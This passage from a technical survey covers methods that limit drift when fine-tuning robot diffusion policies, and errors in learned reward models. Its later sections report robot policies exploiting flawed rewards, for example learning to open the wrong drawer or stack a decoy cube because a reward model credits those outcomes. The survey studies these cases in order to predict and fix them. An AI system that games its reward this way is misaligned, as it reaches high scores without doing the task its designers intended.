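| TRQAM | 68% | 99% | 81% | 19% |
| SQAM | 75% | 85% | 58% | 54% |

On two cubes, the team switched the new term off because large values of $c$ lowered success. When they repeated the budget sweep, small budgets were again a reliable default, and Puzzle-4x4 again did better with larger ones. They suggest that critics, rather than policy updates, may now be the main obstacle in this kind of training. The gain on four cubes supports that view, but the same term improved TRQAM much less.

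### OGPO

Off-policy Generative Policy Optimization (OGPO) uses a critic without following its gradient. For each state drawn from stored experience, the policy generates a group of action chunks, and the critic scores them. A chunk's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and a PPO update makes the denoising steps that produced above-average chunks more likely. This is the inner layer of decisions in DPPO, with the critic's estimate as the final reward. Only critic training requires new robot data, so the policy can learn from many chunks that the robot never executes.

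That efficiency also makes critic errors easier to exploit. In Patil and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot lost one point for each time step before it finished the task. Basic OGPO soon learned to finish faster, but its success rate then oscillated on Tool Hang and leveled off on Transport. Camera images made the problem worse. On Square, a policy that used images learned well when its critic received exact object positions, but training failed when the critic used images too.

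Patil and colleagues propose two remedies. OGPO+ also trains the policy to imitate the robot's own successful attempts. A further version, OGPO+CA, ignores a chunk unless several critics all agree on whether it is better or worse than average. When they agree, the update uses the advantage estimate closest to zero. OGPO+CA largely removed the drop in performance at the start of online training and stabilized learning from images, where imitating successes was not enough.

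Neither remedy ties the policy to human demonstrations. The stored successes come from the robot, so they change as its behavior changes, and PPO's clipping limits change relative to a recent policy. Patil and colleagues report that OGPO produces actions outside the range of the demonstrations. In a simulated Push-T task with no limit on movement size, it learned larger movements that finished the task sooner. When they added a penalty for large movements, it stayed closer to the cloned policy.

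OGPO preserved some variety in a comparison of 64 action chunks from each policy at two moments in Tool Hang. Its chunks became very similar where the task required precision but still varied elsewhere, mainly in directions that barely changed the critic's estimate. The sample is small, and this variety gives little information about where the average action has moved.

### Whether to pretrain the critic

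Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), a separate group from TRQAM's, tested whether it helps to pretrain the critic on the same recordings as the policy. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, they compared pairs of runs on six simulated manipulation tasks. Both runs in a pair started from the same pretrained policy, but one had a pretrained critic and the other a random one. Pretraining the critic helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Any early advantage disappeared as training continued.

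The team thinks this happens because a critic trained on demonstrations learns how well the pretrained policy will do after each action, while fine-tuning requires an estimate of how well an improved policy would do. The demonstrations also contain few alternative actions. If all the demonstrators took nearly the same action in a state, the critic can learn how promising the state is without learning which actions are better. Three attempts to maximize the critic's value during pretraining didn't fix the problem.

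More varied experience helped. The team trained several policies on the same demonstrations, ran all of them in simulation, and used the results to start the critic's online training. On average, fine-tuning performance was 1.26 times that with ordinary critic pretraining. With the number of attempts held fixed, five additional policies worked best. Between 10% and 30% of the added attempts were failures, which successful demonstrations can't supply. Because all the policies had learned from the same demonstrations, the critic gained this variety without anyone deliberately sending the robot far from demonstrated behavior.

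The main experiments used EXPO, which limits each correction to 0.1 and chooses among a few sampled and corrected chunks. Those limits keep an untrained critic from moving the robot far in its first attempts. A method that lets the critic rewrite the whole policy might depend more on critic pretraining, although pretraining also had no benefit in a smaller test with another algorithm, RLPD. Patil and colleagues tried an established way of pretraining OGPO's critic, which helped slightly but didn't prevent the policy from collapsing.

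## Penalties and imitation losses that hold the policy near its demonstrations

TRQAM sets a KL budget and varies the temperature to meet it. A simpler approach fixes the weight of a KL penalty before training. Other methods keep training on demonstrations during reward fine-tuning. KL limits and continued training on demonstrations both matter most when the reward leaves out something that the pretrained policy already does well.

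### A fixed price for drift

Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, fine-tune working diffusion policies to follow preferences that the demonstrators never had in mind. They run the policy in simulation and ask a person to compare pairs of states from those runs. A reward model then learns scores $\hat r$ that predict the answers:

$$P(s^1 \text{ preferred to } s^0) = \frac{e^{\hat r(s^1)}}{e^{\hat r(s^0)} + e^{\hat r(s^1)}}$$

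The team collected 1,024 comparisons for each preference and then ran PPO on the denoising steps, much as DPPO does. In Push-T, the preference was to keep the arm out of one corner of the workspace. The reward model scored only the arm's position, so a policy that held the arm far from that corner and never pushed the block would have scored well. The KL penalty was the only part of the training objective that favored pushing the block.

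The divergence between finished action chunks has no usable formula, so FDPP penalizes the path KL, which bounds it from above:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\lVert \mu_k^{\text{new}} - \mu_k^{\text{pre}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\Big]$$

The bound holds because ignoring the partially denoised chunks can't make the policies easier to tell apart. The penalty covers the whole denoising path, so it can increase because of changes that don't affect the robot's movement, such as a different route to the same final action chunk. The penalty also requires $\sigma_k > 0$, so FDPP runs the 50-step DDIM sampler with its noise turned back on.

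FDPP multiplies this sum by a weight $\alpha$ and subtracts it from the reward. (The published objective has a plus sign, presumably by mistake.) With a fixed weight, the policy moves further when moving raises the reward more. Suppose an action is a single number with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward rises by $g$ for each unit of movement. The shift $\delta$ that maximizes $g\delta - \alpha\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ is $\delta = g\sigma^2/\alpha$, which gives a divergence of $g^2\sigma^2/2\alpha^2$. Doubling the scale of the reward, or halving the weight, quadruples the divergence. If a person's comparisons are perfectly consistent, the learned scores can keep growing as the reward model trains, so any fixed weight restrains the policy less.

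Chen and colleagues compared several weights on Push-T. With a large weight, the policy barely changed, while with a small one it followed the preference but became much worse at pushing the block to its target. The effect was less regular on a block-stacking task. Chen and colleagues tune this trade-off by hand and leave automatic tuning to future work.

With the chosen weights, success on Push-T fell from 98% to 90%, and the average attempt grew from 58 to 120 steps because the arm had to take a detour. On stacking, a preference for centering the upper block cut the final offset from 3.9 to 0.9 cm, and success rose from 88% to 92%. A preference for lining up the blocks' edges raised success to 96%. Both stacking preferences agreed with the original task, so they tested the penalty less severely than Push-T did.

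A KL penalty limits how much a model changes, but it doesn't single out the qualities worth preserving. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, measured this in an image generator. With one reward, a sharpness score fell from 1,064 to 208 under the default KL weight. A larger weight raised it only to 331, even though the reward was slightly higher than before. The sharpness score doesn't apply to robot movements, but a KL penalty on a robot policy also doesn't distinguish the parts of a movement worth keeping from the rest.

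### Which way the divergence runs

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The version used so far, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, averages over what the new policy does and is called reverse KL. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over what the pretrained policy did. They put very different prices on the same change:

| Change in behavior | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
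|---|---|---|
| A 10% behavior becomes a 1% behavior | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| A 10% behavior disappears | 0.11 | infinite |
| A one-in-a-million action becomes a 10% behavior | 1.06 | 0.11 |

*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) found forward KL better than reverse KL at preventing out-of-distribution actions. Judging by what each one penalizes, reverse KL should be better at this, and forward KL at preventing mode collapse. The result differs because of how the two penalties enter the paper's training loss.

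Their method, FKPD, learns from pairs of recorded motion segments without a separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred segment more likely relative to the rejected one. As in RoboFFT, a lower denoising error stands in for a higher likelihood. The forward KL term simplifies to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \text{const} - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

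where $\mathcal{D}$ is the original dataset. Apart from the constant, this is the ordinary behavior cloning loss, so a forward KL penalty amounts to continued training on the recordings.

The reverse KL version comes from research on image models. In its loss, the penalty appears only as the frozen pretrained model's denoising errors on the two segments. Training can't change those errors, so they merely shift the target for the gap between the segments. Both segments can become less likely as long as the gap widens.

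Shan and colleagues recorded the percentage change in success or return during preference training on six simulated tasks:

| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40 | +22 | −42 |
| Drawer Open | +47 | +7 | −74 |
| Button Press | +59 | +61 | −100 |
| Walker2D | +75 | −89 | −95 |
| Hopper | +65 | −34 | −98 |
| HalfCheetah | +15 | −45 | −101 |

They also tracked denoising errors on two of the tasks. Without a penalty, the errors rose sharply on both preferred and rejected segments. The errors rose noticeably with reverse KL and stayed near their original level with forward KL.

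These results are good evidence that a cloning loss helps in this kind of training. They don't show that forward KL beats an explicit reverse KL penalty such as FDPP's, which acts directly on the trained policy's denoising steps. The training was entirely offline, so the robot never got to try unfamiliar actions and learn that they failed. The manipulation recordings came from a mediocre automatic policy and the preferences from a script, so the experiments didn't test closeness to human demonstrations.

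### Keeping a cloning loss

Reward fine-tuning can use this idea directly by adding the cloning loss to the reward objective with a fixed weight. In *IN-RIL*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) included DPPO with an added cloning loss as a baseline. This baseline scored below plain DPPO on all seven simulated tasks in the comparison, with 64% against 90% on Square and 41% against 89% on Transport. They argue that such terms need careful balancing and can restrain the policy too much. The comparison has only one result per task, so a smaller weight might have done better.

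IN-RIL alternates the two objectives, with one imitation update after every $m$ reward updates. Values of $m$ from 5 to 15 worked well on most tasks. Simple alternation did considerably worse, because an imitation update can undo the gains from the preceding reward updates. IN-RIL has two ways to prevent this.

When both objectives train the same network, IN-RIL removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. Suppose the reward update to two weights is $(1, 0)$ and the imitation update is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the opposing parts gives $(0.64, 0.48)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, respectively. To a first approximation, neither update now makes the other objective worse. The alternative is to train two networks, a residual correction on the reward and a base policy on imitation.

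IN-RIL raised DPPO's success on Transport from 89% to 95%. IDQL, a critic-based method, improved much more, from 12% to 88%. On Square, DPPO with IN-RIL needed 62% fewer environment steps to converge, though its final success rose only from 90% to 91%. The two-network version improved success on four of five furniture assembly tasks, including lamp assembly with low starting randomness, where it rose from 63% to 98%. In that version, the imitation updates hold the base policy near the demonstrations but don't restrain the residual correction.

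Gao and colleagues also measured drift, which the original DPPO experiments did not. They tracked the cloning loss on Hopper, Transport and Square while fine-tuning with the reward alone. The loss rose sharply, which by the forward KL formula means the policies were becoming less likely to produce the demonstrated actions, even on tasks where their success was rising. With interleaved imitation, the increase was limited, and the loss often fell again after an early rise. However, the cloning loss covers only demonstrated states, so it can't detect what the policy does in states outside the demonstrations.

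### Weighting and labeling experience

Other methods train only by imitation and use the reward to set how strongly the policy imitates each recorded action. Advantage-weighted regression multiplies the cloning loss on each action by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than expected. Ideally, this produces the same exponential reweighting as KL-regularized training. Poor actions get weights near zero, so the method barely uses much of the data.

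*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) avoids this waste by labeling the data instead. Its method, RECAP, fine-tunes a large flow-matching model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain before success. An action has a high advantage if the next 50 steps brought the robot closer to success than the value function had predicted. The policy trains on all the data, with an extra text input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the policy is deployed, this input is always set to "positive".

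This has a built-in limit on drift. Let $p$ be the share of actions in a given state that have the positive label. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid a, s)}{p} \le \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{p}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of actions in the data. No action can become more than $1/p$ times as likely, and the KL divergence can't exceed $\ln(1/p)$. If 40% of actions are positive, the limits are a factor of 2.5 and 0.92 nats. If 10% are, they are a factor of 10 and 2.30 nats. As with best-of-N selection, an inaccurate value function can't break these limits, provided the network learns the labeled data accurately.

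However, RECAP sets the share across all the data for a task, so $p$ may be much smaller in particular states. The share is usually about 40% during fine-tuning. For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues lowered it to 10%, which permits more drift, because the policy trained on demonstrations was reliable but slow and they wanted to make it faster.

Users can also sharpen the policy after training with guidance, which follows the velocity

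$$v + \beta\,(v_{\text{positive}} - v)$$

where $v$ is the policy's prediction without a label. With $\beta = 1$ this is the "positive" policy, and larger values extrapolate beyond it. Amin and colleagues use 1.5 to 2.5 where guidance helps. They found that higher values can push actions to the edge of what the model has learned and cause "overly aggressive motions".

The reference for RECAP's limit also changes, because the data include attempts by earlier versions of the policy and so resemble the original demonstrations less with each round. To reduce drift, RECAP starts each round of training from the pretrained weights instead of the latest ones. It also always gives human corrections the positive label, which moves the policy back toward human behavior.

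On physical robots folding T-shirts and shorts, RECAP completed far more successful folds per hour than advantage-weighted regression or a version of PPO. Advantage-weighted regression had a reasonable success rate but was slow. PPO's usual clipping couldn't restrain the flow model, so the team replaced it with the penalty from *Simple Policy Optimization*. PPO then needed a tight limit of 0.01 to stay stable and performed poorly. All three methods learned from the same recorded data, which put PPO at a disadvantage because it is designed to learn from fresh attempts by the current policy.

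### Training without a penalty

In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue against a KL penalty. They fine-tune NavDP, a diffusion policy that plans a mobile robot's path from camera images, with the KL weight set to zero. At each decision, the policy proposes 16 paths. A reward function scores them against a map built from the depth image, so the robot does not need to drive any of them. Training makes paths that score above the group average more likely, with PPO-style clipping. The team trains the last 5 of 16 decoder layers and the output layer (6.8% of the network's weights) and freezes the rest.

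In 11 simulated homes that were absent from training, success rose from 52.0% to 58.7%. DPPO reached 52.7%. The ablations varied several parts of the method:

| Version | Success in unseen homes |
|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 52.0% |
| Last 5 layers trained | 58.7% ± 1.4 |
| Last 2 layers trained | 57.3% ± 1.4 |
| Whole network trained | 52.0% ± 6.6 |
| Last 5 layers, no clipping | 55.3% ± 1.4 |

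Sheng and colleagues write that their ablation confirms the benefit of removing the KL penalty, but none of the published comparisons includes a run with the penalty. The experiments show that the method works without a penalty, but they don't show whether a small one would have helped or hurt.

They explain that clipping and freezing already limit change, while a penalty would stop the policy from adapting to obstacle layouts that were rare in its pretraining data. The results support freezing, since training the whole network erased the average gain and made runs much less consistent. But as in DPPO, neither clipping nor freezing caps the total drift, because the 11.8 million trained weights include the output layer and the reference for clipping changed in each of the eight training rounds.

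The reward more convincingly explains why the method could do without a penalty. It covers reaching the goal, collisions, clearance and smoothness, which are most of what one would want to preserve from the pretrained policy. FDPP's Push-T reward covered only the arm's position, and performance dropped when the penalty was weak. The two findings are compatible if a penalty mainly protects behavior that the reward omits.

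Sheng and colleagues also report fewer collisions, but their simulation tables contain only success rates and path efficiency. Their closest measure of collisions comes from trials on a physical four-legged robot, where any collision ended the trial as a failure. The pretrained policy succeeded in 10 of 20 trials and the fine-tuned one in 14 of 20. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The fine-tuned policy's proposed paths were also much more alike than the pretrained policy's. Sheng and colleagues interpret this as confidence, though it also leaves the robot fewer alternatives.

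### Skills that nobody rewarded

The drop in FDPP's Push-T success directly measures damage to an unrewarded skill. Most other measurements come from supervised fine-tuning of vision-language-action models, large policies such as π0 that follow written instructions.

Fine-tuning a policy on some tasks can severely reduce its success on others. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that training on expert demonstrations of a few tasks brought success on those tasks to 93%. Success on the tasks left out fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and dropped to zero on six of them. Mixing in recordings the policy had produced before this training reduced the damage. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting when a model learned from real-robot recordings one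 task after another. It warns that standard benchmarks can hide the problem because their tasks often appear in the pretraining data.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, but it compares large pretrained models with small policies trained from scratch. A large model can forget less than those policies and still lose skills its users need.

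Reinforcement learning may erode a model's existing abilities less than supervised training does. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained models on a new task with each method and tested them on other tasks, including simulated robot tasks such as opening drawers. Reinforcement learning reached the same performance on the new task with a smaller KL shift and less forgetting, and the size of the shift predicted how much a model forgot. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) builds on similar findings from language models and uses reinforcement learning to teach robots new skills in sequence. The proposed explanation is that the model learns from its own outputs, which keeps each change close to what it already does. This explanation applies better to DPPO than to methods that follow a critic's gradient toward actions the policy has never produced.

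A robot can get worse at a rewarded skill when a new reward competes with it. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated robot customs such as keeping left while it crossed a group of pedestrians. Reaching the goal added 1 point, and each quarter-second spent breaking the custom subtracted 0.25, so one second on the wrong side canceled the reward for arriving. Under DPPO and ordinary residual correction, the success rate dropped markedly at times during training. The success rate mostly held steady when the team froze the policy and steered its noise, keeping each noise value between −3 and 3.

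Amin and colleagues note that their pretrained model can perform many more tasks than they evaluated. They tested each fine-tuned version only on its target task, so their results don't show how many other skills each version kept.

### The limits side by side

| Limit | What it bounds | Reference | Typical values | How the team picked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO clipping | Probability ratio of a denoising step, loosely | Policy from the previous iteration | 0.01 on Robomimic | So that clipping affects 10–20% of samples |
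| DSRL noise box | Each coordinate of the noise | Zero | 0.5 to 3 | By task in offline training, from a recommended range online |
| LP-DS target | Average squared shift of the noise | The original noise draw | 0.1, or 0.35 and above | By environment, with success similar above 0.1 |
| TRQAM budget | Average path KL per decision | Pretrained policy | 0.5 to 4 nats | By success on one task from each group |
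| FDPP penalty | No fixed bound; puts a price on path KL | Pretrained policy | No standard weight | By balancing the preference against task success |
| IN-RIL interval | No fixed bound; sets how often imitation occurs | Demonstrations | 1 imitation update per 5–15 reward updates | By comparing seven intervals on reward and cloning loss |
| RECAP label share | Growth in an action's probability | All data recorded so far | 10% to 40% | By task, with 10% chosen for speed |
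| RECAP guidance | No fixed bound; sets the degree of extrapolation | Policy without a label | 1.5 to 2.5 | By results, avoiding aggressive motions |
| Layer freezing | Which weights can change | Pretrained weights | 5 of 16 decoder layers | By success in unseen homes |

The teams chose all of these values for task success, speed or stable training, and derived none of them from a safety requirement. RECAP's guidance range comes closest because Amin and colleagues based it on how the robot moved, but they stated no limit on speed or force.

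A KL budget derived from a safety requirement would be much smaller than TRQAM's usual small setting of 0.5 nats. Suppose the pretrained policy takes some dangerous action in one decision out of 1,000. A budget of 0.5 nats would allow that rate to rise to about 128 in 1,000. Guaranteeing no more than 2 in 1,000 would require a budget of about 0.0004 nats, which is over a thousand times smaller and would leave almost no room to improve the policy. Restricting the dangerous action separately would be much more practical.

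Values from different methods aren't directly comparable, because a noise coordinate, a probability ratio and a penalty weight are different quantities. Even two limits in nats can apply to different quantities. LP-DS's usual target corresponds to a nominal 0.18 nats of noise shift per decision, while TRQAM's budget applies to the path KL, which can be several times the divergence between final actions. A robot that replans every 5 steps also makes ten times as many decisions as one that replans every 50, so the same budget per decision allows ten times as much total divergence over an episode.

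A fair comparison would start every method from the same pretrained policy and, after fine-tuning, report the success rate alongside a common measure of drift, such as the cloning loss on held-out demonstrations.

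## Errors in the reward and behavior nobody demonstrated

A comparison that reports both success and drift can still miss a serious problem. A policy can succeed more often and drift by an ordinary amount, yet learn unwanted behavior because that behavior increased its reward.

### Where rewards come from

In simulation, the reward usually comes from the simulator's exact record of where every object is, but a person still has to choose what to measure, and a sensible-looking choice can fail. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open a drawer and tried withholding the reward if any other object moved by more than 1 mm. The initial policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those successes it moved another drawer by more than 1 mm. Training with this rule cut the number of successes to 25.

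A physical robot has no such record, so a person often watches each attempt and labels it. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboReward* when they used DSRL, the noise-steering method, to improve a diffusion policy on a physical arm. Success rose from 5% to 75% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer, with each rate measured over 20 trials. Training took 6,000 steps per task and each attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so a person had to label at least 86 attempts per task. That is manageable for noise steering, but each of Luo and colleagues' main training runs used 5,040 attempts.

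A success classifier replaces the person with a model that answers yes or no. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model asked directly for a yes or no labeled too many failed attempts as successes. *VLAW* therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labeled attempts. Classifier errors also slow learning. In simulated Robomimic tasks, Lee and colleagues found that a learned yes-or-no reward worked much worse than a learned score for partial progress. The partial-progress score did nearly as well as the simulator's true yes-or-no reward.

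Reward models give such scores for many tasks, using only a video and a written instruction. RoboReward, from the same team, rates a finished attempt from 1 to 5. Most robot recordings show successes, so the team made artificial failures by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot hadn't followed. Its training set has about 45,000 scored examples.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million recordings to estimate both progress and the probability of success at every frame. The model also learns from real failures. Nobody has to decide how much progress a failed attempt made, because the model only has to learn that a successful attempt at the same task is better. Other training examples play part of a video backward, or pair a video with the instruction for a different task and set its progress to zero.

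### Mistakes that lower success

These models cannot judge some behavior reliably because few failures have been recorded. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) examined three leading reward models and found that all three gave too much credit to unsafe interactions, poor execution and shortcuts that only appear to complete the task. A policy can learn to exploit these errors during training. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a simulated nut-assembly task using only a general vision-language model's judgments. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task.

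Less extreme reward errors can slow improvement without stopping it. When Lee and colleagues replaced human labels with RoboReward in their hardware experiment, the success rate reached 50% instead of 75% on the monkey task and 80% instead of 90% on the drawer task. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, it reached only 10% and 45%.

Liang and colleagues compared RoboReward and Robometer as rewards for steering the noise of π0, a flow-matching policy, on another physical arm. The robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. During training, RoboReward marked 51 attempts as successful, but 45 of them were failures, many involving the wrong object. Robometer marked 18 as successful, all correctly. Over 20 test trials, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. A higher success rate therefore doesn't show that the reward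 is accurate, since the policy improved with RoboReward even though most of the attempts it marked as successful were failures.

In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then cover the pot. RoboReward often gave the full reward when the corn landed near the pot, and the policy trained on these rewards often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack. The success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward but rose to 70% with Robometer.

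Robometer's estimates were also seriously wrong in later hardware trials. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) used it to steer π0 on three tasks, with 20 test trials per result. On cup stacking, success fell from 45% before training to 5% afterward. Some cups in the scene were already stacked, and Robometer estimated about 50% progress before the robot had moved any. The reward also included a person's label of whether each attempt succeeded, but that did not prevent the drop.

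Adapting Robometer with a few examples of failure raised average success across the three tasks from 40% to between 60% and 73%. The team used five or ten examples per task from one of four sources: failures that a person guided the arm through, the policy's own attempts, videos of human hands, or simulation. With 20 of the policy's own attempts per task, however, Robometer scored worse on a test set than it did without adaptation, possibly because it was trained for longer.

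### Opening the wrong drawer

In those examples, a low success rate at least gives a warning. Luo and colleagues found a failure that grows while success rises.

Their simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. The simulator determines the outcome, so the reward model's output doesn't affect the measurement.

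The initial diffusion policy was trained on demonstrations, without a learned reward. In 512 test attempts it succeeded 88 times (17.2%), opened the wrong drawer 72 times (14.1%) and failed in some other way 352 times (68.8%). The team then trained all 251.7 million parameters of the policy's denoiser with PPO, as in DPPO, using five denoising steps. Each attempt received one reward at the end, equal to Robometer's estimate of the probability of success.

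In the control runs, the reward was instead how far the middle drawer had actually opened, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy, the optimizer and the number of attempts were the same. The table gives changes in percentage points, with approximate 95% intervals:

| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| True task completion | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |
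| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward's score | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |

The first two rows average five training runs each, and the others average three. With three more runs each for Robometer and true completion, Robometer produced 8.3 ± 3.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control. Random differences between training runs are very unlikely to explain this increase (p = 0.0002). Only the reward differed, so it caused the increase.

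The success rate also understates the damage, because it counts an attempt that opens both drawers as a success. Across the eight Robometer runs, the share of attempts that opened only the correct drawer rose by 4.8 points and the share that opened both rose by 5.1, so about half of the added successes also opened the wrong drawer. With true completion as the reward, the increases were 10.8 and 3.7 points.

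Robometer's published recipe makes the error worse by ending an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. The robot receives a penalty for every step until then. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate exceeded this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also did so earlier on average in the failures, at step 236 compared with step 295 in the successes, so opening the wrong drawer often ended the penalties sooner.

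Robometer's scores apparently depend on whether the task is to open a drawer, but not on which drawer the instruction specifies. When the team rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", every type of outcome scored below 0.02. When they changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. This is consistent with Robometer's clean record with the bowl, because a bowl looks different from the objects around it, whereas these drawers differ mainly in position. Robometer's training included mismatched instructions, but Luo and colleagues argue that reward models also need examples of the same action on a different object in the scene.

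### Why accuracy and success both look good

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer got 0.850, which looks good.

That figure averages two very different results. Robometer ranked successes above ordinary failures 91.4% of the time, but above wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time. Wrong-object failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, so

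$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

The growth in wrong-object failures doesn't require Robometer to prefer them to successes. On average it gave successes 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. The exponential reweighting from KL-regularized training shows what follows from these scores. As a simplification, give every attempt the average score for its outcome. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights are

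$$0.172\,e^{0.64/0.5} \approx 0.618, \qquad 0.141\,e^{0.61/0.5} \approx 0.476, \qquad 0.688\,e^{0.18/0.5} \approx 0.985$$

for successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, respectively. Dividing by their sum, 2.08, gives the new probabilities. Other temperatures give:

| Temperature | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
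| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common because both score far above the ordinary failures they replace. As optimization strengthens, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the current average for all attempts. In this simplified example, wrong-object failures keep increasing until the overall average reaches 0.61, at a temperature of about 0.11. Only stronger optimization would begin to replace them with successes.

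Luo and colleagues also did the calculation with the individual scores of all 512 attempts, choosing the temperature to match the increase in reward during training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The increases measured over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The match is only approximate, partly because training can create new behavior, which reweighting can't do. When the reward was true completion, the calculation predicted that wrong-object failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9.

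Strong optimization can also reduce success if wrong-object failures receive the highest scores. This happened when the team froze the denoiser and trained a small selector to choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one Robometer run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

Offline accuracy therefore gives only limited information about a reward's effect on training. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy it trained. They compared models from different stages of training, including one with no training on robot rewards. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared 15 combinations of reward and task on hardware and found correlations of only 0.40 and 0.24 for two measures of accuracy, neither statistically significant. Offline scores did identify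 the disastrous cup-stacking reward, but they didn't reliably rank the better ones. Accuracy may be more useful for identifying bad reward models than for ranking decent ones.

### Predicting the failure before training

The scores come from the initial policy's attempts, so anyone can check them before running 5,040 attempts for training. Luo and colleagues propose running the initial policy, labeling the outcomes and comparing the average score of wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts those failures could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts in their studies. On a physical robot, a person could label the outcomes by watching the videos.

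The team tested the method on a second simulated task, in which the robot has to place a bright red target cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube is either blue or nearly the same red. The initial policy learned from 48 demonstrations, half stacking the target and half the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by position instead of color. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whether that cube was the target or the decoy.

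For each of three arrangements, the team predicted before training whether decoy stacks would become more common:

| Arrangement | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after Robometer training |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, training with both decoy colors | No increase | 18% → 0% |

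All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated decoy stacks. In the third, the policy had to choose one position for both decoy colors. Robometer scored the target much higher than the blue decoy, and this outweighed the higher scores it gave to the second position.

The second arrangement shows why the choice of comparison matters. Decoy stacks averaged about 0.52, well above the 0.34 for all attempts, so comparing those two averages would have predicted an increase in them. But the policy was choosing between two positions, and a decoy stack mainly replaced a target stack, which averaged 0.73. The check therefore requires understanding how the policy chooses, and it covers only the kinds of failure that people have thought to label.

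Across both tasks, the check's predictions were correct in all nine studies with full training of the denoiser, and the team made seven of those predictions in advance. This is good evidence for the method on these two tasks, although the studies have much in common and so are a narrower test than nine more varied studies would be.

### Taking away the credit

The simplest fix is a reward that scores the wrong behavior lower. The team trained a small success classifier on simulator labels for 384 drawer attempts, then used it as the reward to train a different initial policy. That policy had already been trained on learned rewards and started with 16.6% wrong-object failures. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures changed by −1.2 ± 2.6 points. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's worked about as well. Both rewards require task-specific labels.

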